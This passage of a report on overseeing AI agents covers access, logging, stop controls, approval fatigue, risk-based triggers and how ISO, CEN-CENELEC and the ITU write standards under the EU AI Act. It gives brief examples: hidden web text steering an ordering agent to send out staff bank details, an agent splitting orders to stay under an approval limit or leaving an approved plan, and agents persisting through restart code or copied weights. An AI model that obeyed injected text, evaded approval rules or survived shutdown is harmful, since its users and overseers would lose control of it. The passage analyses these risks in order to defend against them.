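Many organisations apparently can't do this quickly. In the Kiteworks figures, 60% couldn't promptly terminate a misbehaving agent and 55% couldn't isolate AI systems from the wider network. These figures have the same commercial bias as the one on access. Shared passwords would help explain them, though, since a company can't easily cancel an agent's credentials if an employee also uses them.

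Shutting down one program may not be enough to stop an agent. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US agencies advise developers to map and restrict the ways an agent's activity could continue, such as code that restarts it later or a copy of the model's weights on another machine. Short-lived credentials offer some protection. If every token expires after five minutes and the system refuses to renew it, even a forgotten copy of the agent soon loses access to the company's systems.

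The AI Act will require that overseers of a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. A button helps only if someone knows when to press it and which agent to stop, and OpenAI didn't know this for several days in July. A company can test its readiness with a drill that measures the time from the first alert to the agent's last action.

### Human approval, and the six practices compared

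Approval is probably the most visible of the six practices, and many regulators support it. Singapore's framework calls for human approval at significant points, the Financial Stability Board wants risk-based triggers, and European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight. The evidence that approvers catch harmful actions is much weaker than this support suggests.

| Practice | Use with agents | Evidence | Formal text | How settled |
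|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Early, with many people still sharing passwords | Past incidents involving stolen or shared credentials | NIST's ten tenets, which current standards don't fully meet | Emerging |
| Least-privilege access | Widely accepted but poorly enforced | Good reasons to expect it to work, and tests in which broad access allowed unauthorised actions | NIST security guidelines and joint guidance from six agencies | Principle established, methods for agents emerging |
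| Activity logs | Routine, but may not separate agents from users | Strong for investigation, weak for prevention | AI Act for high-risk systems | Close to established, without a common format |
| Live monitoring | Unclear outside large developers | Mixed, with a serious failure at OpenAI | Voluntary US and joint guidance | Emerging |
| Ability to stop an agent | Often missing, on a vendor's figures | Depends on noticing the problem in time | AI Act for high-risk systems, and voluntary US practices | Goal widely accepted, methods emerging |
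| Human approval | Common in coding agents | Weak when requests are frequent | AI Act requires oversight but, for most systems, not approval of each action | Widely available, but its form is still changing |

The practices also depend on one another. Suppose a supplier's web page contains hidden text that tells the ordering agent to send out the staff's bank details. The attacker can't access those details, but the agent may be able to. Security engineers call an agent that misuses its authority in this way a "confused deputy". If the agent works under the manager's name, the log will look normal. NIST's tenets combine several controls against this problem, including clear delegation, minimal access and fixed rules that hidden text can't change.

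### Why people approve without reading

NIST compares frequent approval requests to an attack on login systems. Many of these systems send a message to the user's phone to confirm a login. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger this message again and again until the user taps "approve" to make it stop. An agent that asks permission for every small step can also lead its user to approve requests by reflex, even without an attacker, because the user learns that clicking "allow" is how to get the work done.

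Approving requests without reading them can also seem reasonable at the time. Mondaq gives the example of a system that is right 99.7% of the time, which means three requests in a thousand are wrong. If a careful check takes one minute, a person would spend about five and a half hours, on average, to find each mistake. Employers are more likely to notice those lost hours than a mistake that was prevented.

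Researchers have documented automation bias in aviation, medicine and other fields, so there is good reason to expect it in people who oversee agents. There is less direct evidence on agents. NIST drew on public comments and conversations with people in the industry, and Singapore's GovTech reported the mental load on its own developers, but neither measured how many bad requests people approved. Mondaq is probably right that telling staff to "review carefully" won't solve the problem, because the work itself creates the habit.

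Approval can also go wrong when an agent asks for information as well as permission, because a tired user might type in a password. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, warns developers against using such requests to collect sensitive information.

The approval may not even come from a person. Dominic Forrest, the chief technology officer of iProov, points out that if an agent holds a user's password or passkey, the system can't distinguish the agent's approval from the user's. The problem is real, though iProov sells the solution it proposes, which is to check for a live human face. Such a check would show that someone was present when the request arrived, but not that they had read it.

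### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, in which the agent doesn't ask before each action. Users who had completed around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent after an instruction.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching the work as a whole and intervening when it goes wrong. This is plausible, since users who had simply stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often.

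The data don't show that this kind of oversight is safer. People interrupt for many reasons, such as adding a forgotten detail, and Anthropic didn't measure how many harmful actions each group prevented. Heavy users may also have been more confident programmers from the start, in which case experience may have had less effect than the figures suggest. The findings also come from a company that benefits when people give its agents more freedom.

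They may also not apply to other kinds of work. A programmer often watches the agent on the same screen and can undo most changes to code, whereas the restaurant manager is in the kitchen during lunch and won't learn about a bad order until the butter arrives.

### Why risk-based triggers are replacing approval of every step

Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models, were irreversible. If that is roughly right, a rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions would apply to about eight in every 1,000 actions, few enough for someone to read each request properly. This is the main argument for risk-based triggers.

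The estimate relies on Anthropic's own Claude models to classify the actions, which is a weakness. The example of a password reset for an impostor also showed that reversibility isn't the only thing that matters. A sensible rule would also cover actions that expose private data or give someone new access, even if the organisation could later reverse them.

Approval triggers need careful design. If the restaurant requires approval for orders above €500, the agent could place two orders of €300, perhaps without intending to avoid the rule. A daily limit on total spending would close this gap. If the agent itself judges which actions are risky, hidden text on a web page might lead it to treat a large payment as routine. Ordinary software outside the model should therefore apply the rule, as NIST's call to separate permissions from the agent's own decisions implies.

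Some AI companies are developing an alternative that NIST calls a "flight plan". The user approves a plan before the agent starts, and the agent asks again only if it needs to depart from it. The manager might approve a week's orders from three suppliers within a fixed budget. Reading one plan is easier than reading fifty requests, and the manager can do it at a quiet time of day. But the plan offers little protection unless the software blocks everything outside it, since an agent that can't complete a step as planned may try another way that the manager didn't approve.

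Mondaq recommends checking whether these arrangements work by reviewing random samples of approved actions and by planting bad requests. A company could also use the results to set its triggers, raising the threshold until there are few enough requests for people to catch the planted ones.

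## Who writes the standards, and how does a draft become one?

None of the six practices for overseeing agents has a single agreed form yet. Many organisations are trying to define one, and they differ a lot in who gets a vote and in what happens to a company that ignores what they decide.

### The bodies and their authority

ISO and the IEC work on AI through SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, so a British engineer takes part through the British Standards Institution (BSI, unrelated to the German security office with the same initials). Some other standards bodies let companies or individual engineers join directly.

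| Body | Who decides | What its documents can do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Voluntary international standards, which countries can adopt as their own |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Governments, with companies and universities also taking part | Voluntary recommendations, which governments can write into their rules |
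| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee on AI | European national standards bodies | European standards, some of which support EU law |
| ETSI, the European body for telecoms | Mostly companies, though national bodies vote on European standards | European standards, including some on the security of AI |
| British Standards Institution | Committees of British experts | British standards, and the UK's vote in ISO |
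| American National Standards Institute (ANSI) | Accredits other organisations to write American standards | Represents the US in ISO |
| TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | Experts working under the government's standards administration | National standards, most of them voluntary |
| IEEE, a professional association of engineers | Engineers and companies that join a ballot | Voluntary technical standards |
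| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Anyone who takes part, as an individual | Internet protocols, such as OAuth |
| OpenID Foundation | Its members | Specifications for logging in and proving identity |
| FIDO Alliance | Its member companies | Specifications for passkeys, which replace passwords |
| OWASP, a software security non-profit | Volunteers | Free guides and lists of common risks, including risks of agents |

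A standards body usually can't force a company to follow its standards. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, standards can define how an agent proves its identity and what evidence it must leave behind, but governments decide who has to comply, who inspects them and what the penalties are.

Official status still matters, but it is a poor guide to influence. Under world trade rules, governments are expected to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, and in the EU only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can write harmonised standards. The IETF has no formal membership or government backing, yet its OAuth standard is probably in wider daily use than anything SC 42 has published.

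NIST is not a regulator. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and it writes guidance, runs tests and brings companies together.

### From proposal to published standard

The AI Standards Hub describes six broad stages that standards go through at most bodies, starting with a proposal, though the details vary. ISO/IEC sets out its own procedure in its Directives (2026), and JTC 1 adds some rules in the *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (ISO/IEC, 2023). Suppose someone wants an international standard on spending limits for AI agents.

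**Proposal.** A national body submits the idea for a standard, preferably with a first draft. The committee's participating members (the countries that have agreed to work on its projects) normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must agree. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of the countries in favour must also nominate experts, so countries can't simply vote for work they expect others to do.

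**Working draft.** The experts write and rewrite the text until they reach consensus among themselves.

At the committee draft stage, the participating countries have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus. If an important group keeps objecting, the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they don't have to succeed. Sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", though the objectors can appeal. Whether a draft has consensus therefore depends quite heavily on the judgement of a few officeholders.

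**Enquiry.** All national bodies now have 12 weeks to vote. At least two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. The second condition is often harder to meet. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, 20 votes in favour would satisfy the first condition, but the draft would need 23 to satisfy both. Abstentions don't count, nor do votes against that come without technical comments.

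**Approval and publication.** A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the national bodies have six weeks to vote again on a final text, with the same thresholds and no further technical changes allowed. If it passes, ISO and the IEC publish it within six weeks.

The committee must review a first edition within five years. It can then confirm the standard any number of times, for up to 12 years each time, or revise it earlier.

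The votes and the comment period alone normally take 38 weeks. Drafting and dealing with comments take up most of the remaining time. ISO and the IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee gets its one extension of up to a year. A project that began in December 2023, when OpenAI's researchers proposed their practices for agents, could therefore have reached its final vote as late as December 2026 without missing a deadline.

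European standards go through a similar process, with a public enquiry and a vote weighted towards larger countries. According to training material from Standards Norway, countries must withdraw national standards that conflict with a new European one. ISO has no such rule, so a European standard does more to make practice uniform.

### When practice is not ready for a standard

A committee that can't yet write a good standard has three other options.

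| Document | When the committee may choose it | Vote needed to publish | Can it contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Specification (TS) | The subject is still developing, or members can't agree on a standard | Two-thirds of participating members voting | Yes |
| Publicly Available Specification | The market needs something urgently | Simple majority of participating members voting | Yes, but it lapses after six years unless the committee converts it |
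| Technical Report | The committee wants to share information, such as a survey of current methods | Simple majority of participating members voting | No, and it can't contain recommendations either |

ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, shows why the first option can suit AI oversight. It deals with the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning whether a person or another system can step in and change what they are doing. It covers how to observe a system's state, move it safely into another state, hand over control, and test all this.

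Handing over control is harder than pressing a stop button. If the restaurant manager takes over from the ordering agent halfway through the weekly order, the manager needs to know which suppliers have accepted and which payments are pending. The handover takes time, and the agent has to act sensibly in the meantime. Engineers have long experience of this problem with aircraft and industrial machines, but much less with software agents.

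A technical specification lets a committee write testable requirements for a less settled subject while acknowledging that the methods may change. ISO and the IEC allow competing specifications, which is useful when two approaches both look promising, as long as none contradicts an existing international standard. But a buyer who sees "ISO/IEC" and a number on a supplier's website may not notice the letters "TS", or know that they mean the subject is less settled.

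### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 check

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. An auditor checks, for example, whether managers have approved an AI policy, whether someone assesses risks and effects on people, and whether the organisation audits itself and corrects what it finds. The organisation decides which of the 38 controls listed in an annex it needs, and must justify leaving any out.

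The certificate therefore covers how the organisation is managed, and an auditor does not test whether a particular agent is safe. A restaurant chain could probably earn one with a written procedure for setting its agents' spending limits, records of the risks it considered, and a yearly review, even if the limits it chose were much too high. The chain also defines the certificate's scope, so it could certify its head office and leave out the kitchens.

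The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act, citing "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. ISO/IEC 42001 does ask organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, so the difference is one of emphasis, but it matters when a company decides which risks are acceptable.

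The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 put ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management, to a vote for adoption as a European standard. If it is adopted, companies could easily misread its status, because a certificate for it would not give them a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, applies to the companies that issue the certificates. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems, including requirements for what auditors must know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. An accreditation body can use it to check a certifier. The standard should make certificates from different auditors more comparable, but it doesn't extend the audit to the safety of individual AI systems.

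SC 42 is working on that gap with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. Their draft, ISO/IEC 42007, gives guidance on designing schemes to assess and certify AI systems themselves. It was at the committee stage from November 2025 to January 2026.

### New work on agents, and where it overlaps

The ITU announced its Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI on 9 July 2026 (ITU, 2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that the ITU uses focus groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists. The group will therefore produce reports and proposed frameworks, which the ITU's security committee, Study Group 17, can turn into standards. The focus group scheduled its first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and its second for Geneva in January 2027.

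The group plans to agree on vocabulary, describe how agents could identify and find one another, and set out how an organisation should establish, continually re-evaluate and withdraw trust in an agent. The ITU's terms of reference also suggest a study of human oversight, covering when a person should intervene, what records to keep and who is accountable. The study would look for ways to keep people in control without making oversight too burdensome at scale, the same problem that tired approvers face in a single company.

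The terms of reference exclude AI governance and protocols for agents, but the group seems unlikely to keep to this. Deciding who is accountable for an agent is governance by most people's definition, and another suggested project would specify the "components and protocols" for enforcing decisions about trust while an agent runs.

The group also has competition within the ITU. Study Group 17 increased its own work items on agents from eight to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update. ITU's *Update of SG17 on agentic AI* (2026), sent to the IETF's leaders, reports that the study group set up a separate standing team on the security of AI and agents in April 2026. A year earlier, the ITU had created a group to coordinate work on "trust" because at least three of its study groups had an interest in the subject (ITU, 2025).

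Agent identity is the most crowded field outside the ITU. NIST is testing existing identity standards, the IETF maintains OAuth, and the OpenID Foundation builds on OAuth. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, wants open standards that let a shop verify that a real person authorised an agent's purchase and set its limits. He names contributions from Google and Mastercard in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). The FIDO Alliance would gain from this work, but Shikiar is right that no single company should control how every shop recognises an agent.

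Work on human oversight and logging overlaps in a similar way, on a smaller scale. SC 42 has drafted guidance on human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105) and a standard on logging (ISO/IEC 24970), while JTC 21 has a draft that covers both subjects, along with transparency, to support the AI Act. Some of this overlap is deliberate, since JTC 21 lists SC 42's logging draft in its programme. These drafts apply to AI systems in general, not specifically to agents.

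Overlapping standards probably do more damage in identity than in human oversight. A restaurant can choose between two guides to approving purchases without affecting its suppliers. But if its agent proves its identity by a method that a supplier's website doesn't recognise, the order fails, or the manager goes back to sharing a password. The ITU seems aware of this. In July it sent the OpenID Foundation its *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026), which included an invitation to join the focus group.

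### Who sits at the table

Most people who write standards do so on their employer's time. A large AI company can send an engineer to meetings for three years and treat the cost as a business expense, while a small charity may have one person covering all its technology policy. This imbalance matters more for AI standards than for screw thread standards, because a committee that decides when a person must be able to overrule an AI system is also deciding about people's rights.

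Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public couldn't check this. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants named their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests.

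CEN and CENELEC tell participants to keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate on them. Their code of conduct also says that participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal, without consent, who else took part or whom those people work for. Even the Commission's officials, who attend as observers, can see on the committee's online platform which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that expert.

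In its February 2026 reply, the Commission defended much of this. It argued that writing technical requirements takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. If it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, it said, companies that make AI systems would have to leave. It also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the court ruling that gave the public access to finished standards doesn't cover drafts or minutes. Publishing them, it said, would harm CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards.

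The need for expertise is a reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't justify hiding which ones do. At JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, Commission officials linked the committee's delays largely to a shortage of technical experts, and excluding the companies that employ many of them would worsen the shortage. The commercial argument doesn't justify secrecy either, because people buy a standard for its text, and a list of its authors' employers would hardly reduce sales. The IETF publishes its drafts and most of its discussions, and its standards are still good enough that much of the internet runs on them.

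The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the Commission gave no response rate and the results are on a platform that outsiders can't access. "Independents" may include consultants who work for AI companies. Counting experts also gives equal weight to someone who attends twice a year and someone who edits the draft every week.

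CEN and CENELEC have worked to widen participation. JTC 21 created an inclusiveness group in January 2023, after small businesses and trade unions proposed it. The trade union confederation chairs the group, and ANEC, a consumer organisation, co-chairs it. The group ran the survey and publishes a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. ANEC has experts in every working group, and the organisation for small businesses leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, which are among the most important.

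The EU also pays for some of this work. Across all subjects, its average yearly grants are €1.65 million for the small-business organisation, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for an environmental coalition and €366,000 for the trade union confederation. These organisations still report that the process is long and costly, and that too few people understand standardisation. They also think patchy participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe, which is plausible because the national bodies cast the formal votes.

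During the public enquiry, anyone in a member country can comment on a draft through the national standards body without joining that body. These comments help catch errors, but a consumer group that first sees the draft at this stage will find it hard to change the basic approach after experts have spent two years on it.

International committees have similar limits. At ISO and the IEC, outside organisations with liaison status can comment and sometimes propose new work, but they can't vote. The ITU is more open in some respects, since anyone from a member country can join its focus group for free. Developing countries are also well represented there. Biometric Update reports that 29 of the 42 national delegations at Study Group 17's June meeting came from countries that borrow from or work with the World Bank as clients. Attendance doesn't show how much of the text these delegations wrote.

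The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was only partly satisfied with the Commission's answers. In a letter of 30 April, she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and tries to include more people, but noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, though she can't force it to comply (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

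## What does the EU's experience show about writing standards to a legal deadline?

Most of the standards the Ombudsman asked about in November 2026 were nearly nineteen months late by then. The European Commission had wanted them by the end of April 2025, fifteen months before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, finished only one of them before that date, and EU lawmakers moved the date.

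### The request and the missed deadline

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have written broad requirements for many products, and standards bodies have supplied the technical detail. For lifts or toys, much of that detail comes from decades of experience making them.

The European Commission sent its first request for AI standards, covering ten subjects, on 22 May 2023. This was more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the drafters started writing standards for a law whose text wasn't final. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) shows that the committee was still circulating a working draft of its general framework for trustworthy AI in November 2024, less than six months before the standards were due.

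According to the European Commission, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The seven officials who observe the committee's work explain the law to the drafters and point out problems, but don't write the text. The Commission had learned from other fields to involve its own officials early. When it relied on outside consultants to assess standards, serious problems often came to light only at the end and led to rejections. The February comments still reached the drafters only two months before the deadline. In June 2025, after the deadline had passed, the Commission issued an amended request that matched the final Act.

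### The shortcut of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the experts had dealt with the comments. Two weeks later, the boards adopted exceptional measures to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

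CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the package, under which a small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups responsible for those drafts would then see them "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without the usual second vote.

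Skipping that vote also means the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing as soon as the current one was out. If an engineer pointed out during the enquiry that a required stop button would be dangerous on a particular machine, the committee could normally correct the text before the final vote. Under the shortcut, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the mistake in it.

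CEN and CENELEC defend the measures as exceptional and temporary, and point out that the enquiry remains open to everyone. Their defence has some merit, since a draft still needs a positive vote and companies may find an imperfect standard more useful than none once the law applies.

The drafters had good reason to object, though. Some had worked on these texts for years, and a small group could now rewrite them and leave everyone else with only a last round of comments. Mistakes are also more serious in a harmonised standard than in ordinary guidance, because of the presumption of conformity. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard. If a problem emerges after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. These safeguards should work fairly well against an obvious error, but less well against a vague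 requirement that almost any company could claim to meet.

### The first standard gets through

EN 18286, on quality management, was ahead of the other drafts. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The enquiry started seven weeks late, and the draft's catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), listed a publication date of 31 January 2027. But CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, more than six months before that date. The October measures may have helped, but it is unclear from the public record whether EN 18286 skipped its second vote.

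The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert dates the legal effect to 14 October 2026, nearly 41 months after the first request.

The citation covers fewer subjects than the standard does. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), companies that follow EN 18286 gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. That article requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures and clear responsibilities for designing, testing and maintaining their AI systems. The standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), but those subjects have their own articles in the Act.

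A company that sells hiring software could therefore follow EN 18286 in its procedure for designing human oversight, and an inspector would have to presume that the procedure was adequate. The inspector could still ask whether a recruiter can actually overrule the software. That question falls under Article 14, which no cited standard covers yet.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, manufacturers cannot take products out of the high-risk category by following harmonised standards and checking the products themselves, though some had hoped to do so (Mondaq, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*).

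The Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose because of its different idea of risk, and EN 18286 shows what it wanted instead. In ordinary quality management, a company decides what counts as quality based on its customers' needs and its own aims. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the draft of EN 18286 as redefining quality around regulatory compliance, which Smith reads as compliance with the whole Act. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse much of its paperwork, such as audit records, but not its judgements about which risks are acceptable.

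### Three drafts still on the way

CEN-CENELEC sent its draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, to national members for enquiry in May 2026. Its logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), prEN 18229-1, was public by July, when Slovenia's standards body issued its edition.

Human oversight took longer to get its own document. It originally shared a draft with logging and transparency, according to the Serbian standards catalogue (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229*, 2025). By March 2026, the committee had moved logging elsewhere but still planned to cover transparency and human oversight together (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). On 7 August, the German standards body published prEN 18229-3, a draft that covers human oversight alone. Germans had until 7 October to comment (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

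EN 18286 took almost six months to go from the end of its enquiry to publication, and another three months to be cited. At the same pace, the human oversight standard would miss the 2026 target and be cited around the end of June 2027. This is a rough estimate, and it may be optimistic, because experts agree less about human oversight than about quality management.

### Would the human oversight standard suit agents?

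DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft. According to the free summary in DIN's project record, the draft provides "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service, but the summary doesn't list the requirements. BSI, Britain's standards body, invited comments through its page *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, where the comment counter stood at four, though national committees also submit comments separately.

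Article 14 of the Act gives a better idea of what the standard has to achieve. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A useful standard would explain how a provider can show that people can do these things in practice, for example by testing them with planted errors.

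The restaurant's ordering agent would not be a high-risk system, because buying ingredients isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Recruitment is on the list, so an agent that screens applicants for a job in the same kitchen would be high-risk even if the manager approved every decision. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a duty for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them. They also treat linked agents as one system if their combined work serves a high-risk purpose, so a software company couldn't avoid the duties by having one agent read the applications, another rank them and a third write the rejections.

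Article 14 is harder to apply to such agents than to software that makes a recommendation and waits. A manager can ignore a ranking of applicants, but has no natural opportunity to do so if an agent ranks them and immediately sends the rejections. The standard could require a pause before actions that affect people, or require the provider to justify leaving one out.

The draft is also aimed mainly at providers, even though much of the oversight of an agent depends on its user. A provider can build a clear approval screen, but the restaurant may switch it off or connect the agent to tools the provider never tested. The Act does give organisations that use high-risk systems duties of their own. Even so, the standard will probably suit an agent sold for one fixed purpose better than a general agent that every customer sets up differently.

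### The Omnibus moves the deadline

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The Commission gave missing standards as one reason to change the AI Act, along with missing guidance and delays in naming national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. A compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) also cites the late standards. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It published only a draft in May.

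The lawmakers signed the change on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, education and border management, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and duties for AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices start on 2 August 2028, twelve months later than planned.

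There don't seem to be good figures on what the delay cost. Some companies had already paid for staff, testing and legal advice to be ready by August 2026. A competitor that had done nothing could put off the same expense for another sixteen months and charge less in the meantime. Most of the early work is still useful because the duties will eventually apply, but the companies may have to redo some of it when the standards are final. They may also be slower to prepare the next time the EU sets a deadline, which would make that deadline harder to keep.

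The people the duties protect may lose more. A job applicant rejected by hiring software in spring 2027 will have no right under the Act to expect effective human oversight of that software, although data protection and discrimination law will still apply.

For some systems the delay could last much longer than sixteen months. Mondaq explains that the Act covers high-risk systems already in service before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Under the old timetable, a hiring tool launched in October 2026 would have had to comply from the start. Now it may be exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements. Agents may lose the exemption sooner because their makers update them often, but it is uncertain which updates would count as significant.

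Starting the duties on time would also have caused problems, because each company would have had to work out for itself what the Act required, and small ones would have struggled most. But harmonised standards are voluntary, so the duties could have applied without them. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" in some cases where standards are late. EU lawmakers chose to delay the duties, and the missing standards made that choice easier to defend.

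In December 2025, ETUC expected the Omnibus to have little effect on the standards work. But the new dates are fixed, so the same problem could return if the remaining drafts are delayed by another year.

### Why were the standards late?

The standards were late partly because the deadline was unrealistic. The Commission gave the standards bodies 23 months, whereas ISO and the IEC normally allow a project up to 36 months just to reach its approval stage. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 a little under 38 months after the first request, which isn't especially slow for a standard. The deadline therefore largely explains why EN 18286 was late, but it doesn't fully explain why other drafts are still unfinished after three and a half years.

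One possible reason is that there was too little established practice to write down. The order in which the four drafts appeared supports this. The first was on quality management systems, which companies in other regulated industries have run for decades. The draft on overseeing AI systems came out last, and there is still no agreed way to do that. The same committee wrote all four to support the same law, so comparing them is more informative than comparing drafts from different committees. But different working groups handled the drafts, and some may have had more active experts than others.

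Logging doesn't fit this explanation well. Computer systems have kept logs for decades, yet the logging draft came out months after the quality management draft. Smith mentions that EN 18286 overtook the international logging draft, which had reached consensus but was waiting for its ballot to start. A text can evidently be delayed by procedure after the experts have agreed on it.

Risk management has been delayed partly because the risks are new. There is plenty of established practice, but most of it concerns a different kind of risk. Engineers have good methods for estimating how likely a lift cable is to snap, but much less experience of estimating how likely a hiring tool is to treat older applicants unfairly, or of deciding how much unfairness is too much. Lawyers know more about unfair treatment, but they rarely write technical standards.

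The breadth of the work probably caused delays too. Each standard has to suit products as different as a hiring tool and a medical device, and the committee twice had to narrow the document that covered human oversight. DIN opened its project on the separate draft on 29 May 2026 and published the text ten weeks later. That looks fast compared with the years before, but the narrower scope may not be the reason. The committee may have split off material that was nearly ready, and the October 2025 measures were also in force by then.

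Commission officials have mostly blamed a shortage of technical experts. The technical boards seem to have shared this concern, since they would have had little reason to pause other AI projects if experts had time to spare. Outsiders can't use the October package to test this explanation. The package added no experts and only put a few of the existing ones into a smaller group, so if the six drafts then moved much faster, the main obstacle was probably getting a large group to agree, rather than the number of experts. But CEN and CENELEC didn't name the six drafts in their announcement, and they introduced the pause on other projects and the new voting rule at almost the same time, so outsiders can't tell which change made a difference.

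Thin practice and novelty probably explain more of the remaining delay than a shortage of experts does. More experts would have helped with the drafting, but they couldn't have supplied an agreed method of human oversight when none had been developed. The committee's records would provide a better test. Objections to the oversight draft that were mostly about which methods work would point to thin practice, while whole clauses left empty because nobody had time to write them would point to a shortage of experts. CEN and CENELEC keep most of these records confidential. Greater openness of the kind the Ombudsman wants could allow that test and help the EU set a more realistic deadline next time.

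## When is it too early, or too late, to write a standard?

The EU asked for a standard on human oversight before people had agreed on how to do it, and the standard is late. If the EU had waited for agreement, companies would have gone on forming their own habits. David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* describes this problem for technology in general. While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and routines around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

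AI agents fit this pattern quite well. In 2023, a committee could have chosen a way for agents to identify themselves without disrupting many existing systems, but it would have been guessing what people would use agents for. A committee that starts today knows much more, but many companies have already given agents their employees' passwords, so a new standard would disrupt more existing systems.

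The right time to standardise an oversight practice depends on how fast knowledge about it is changing and how hard a mistake would be to undo. Both vary a lot between practices.

### How people get stuck with a worse standard

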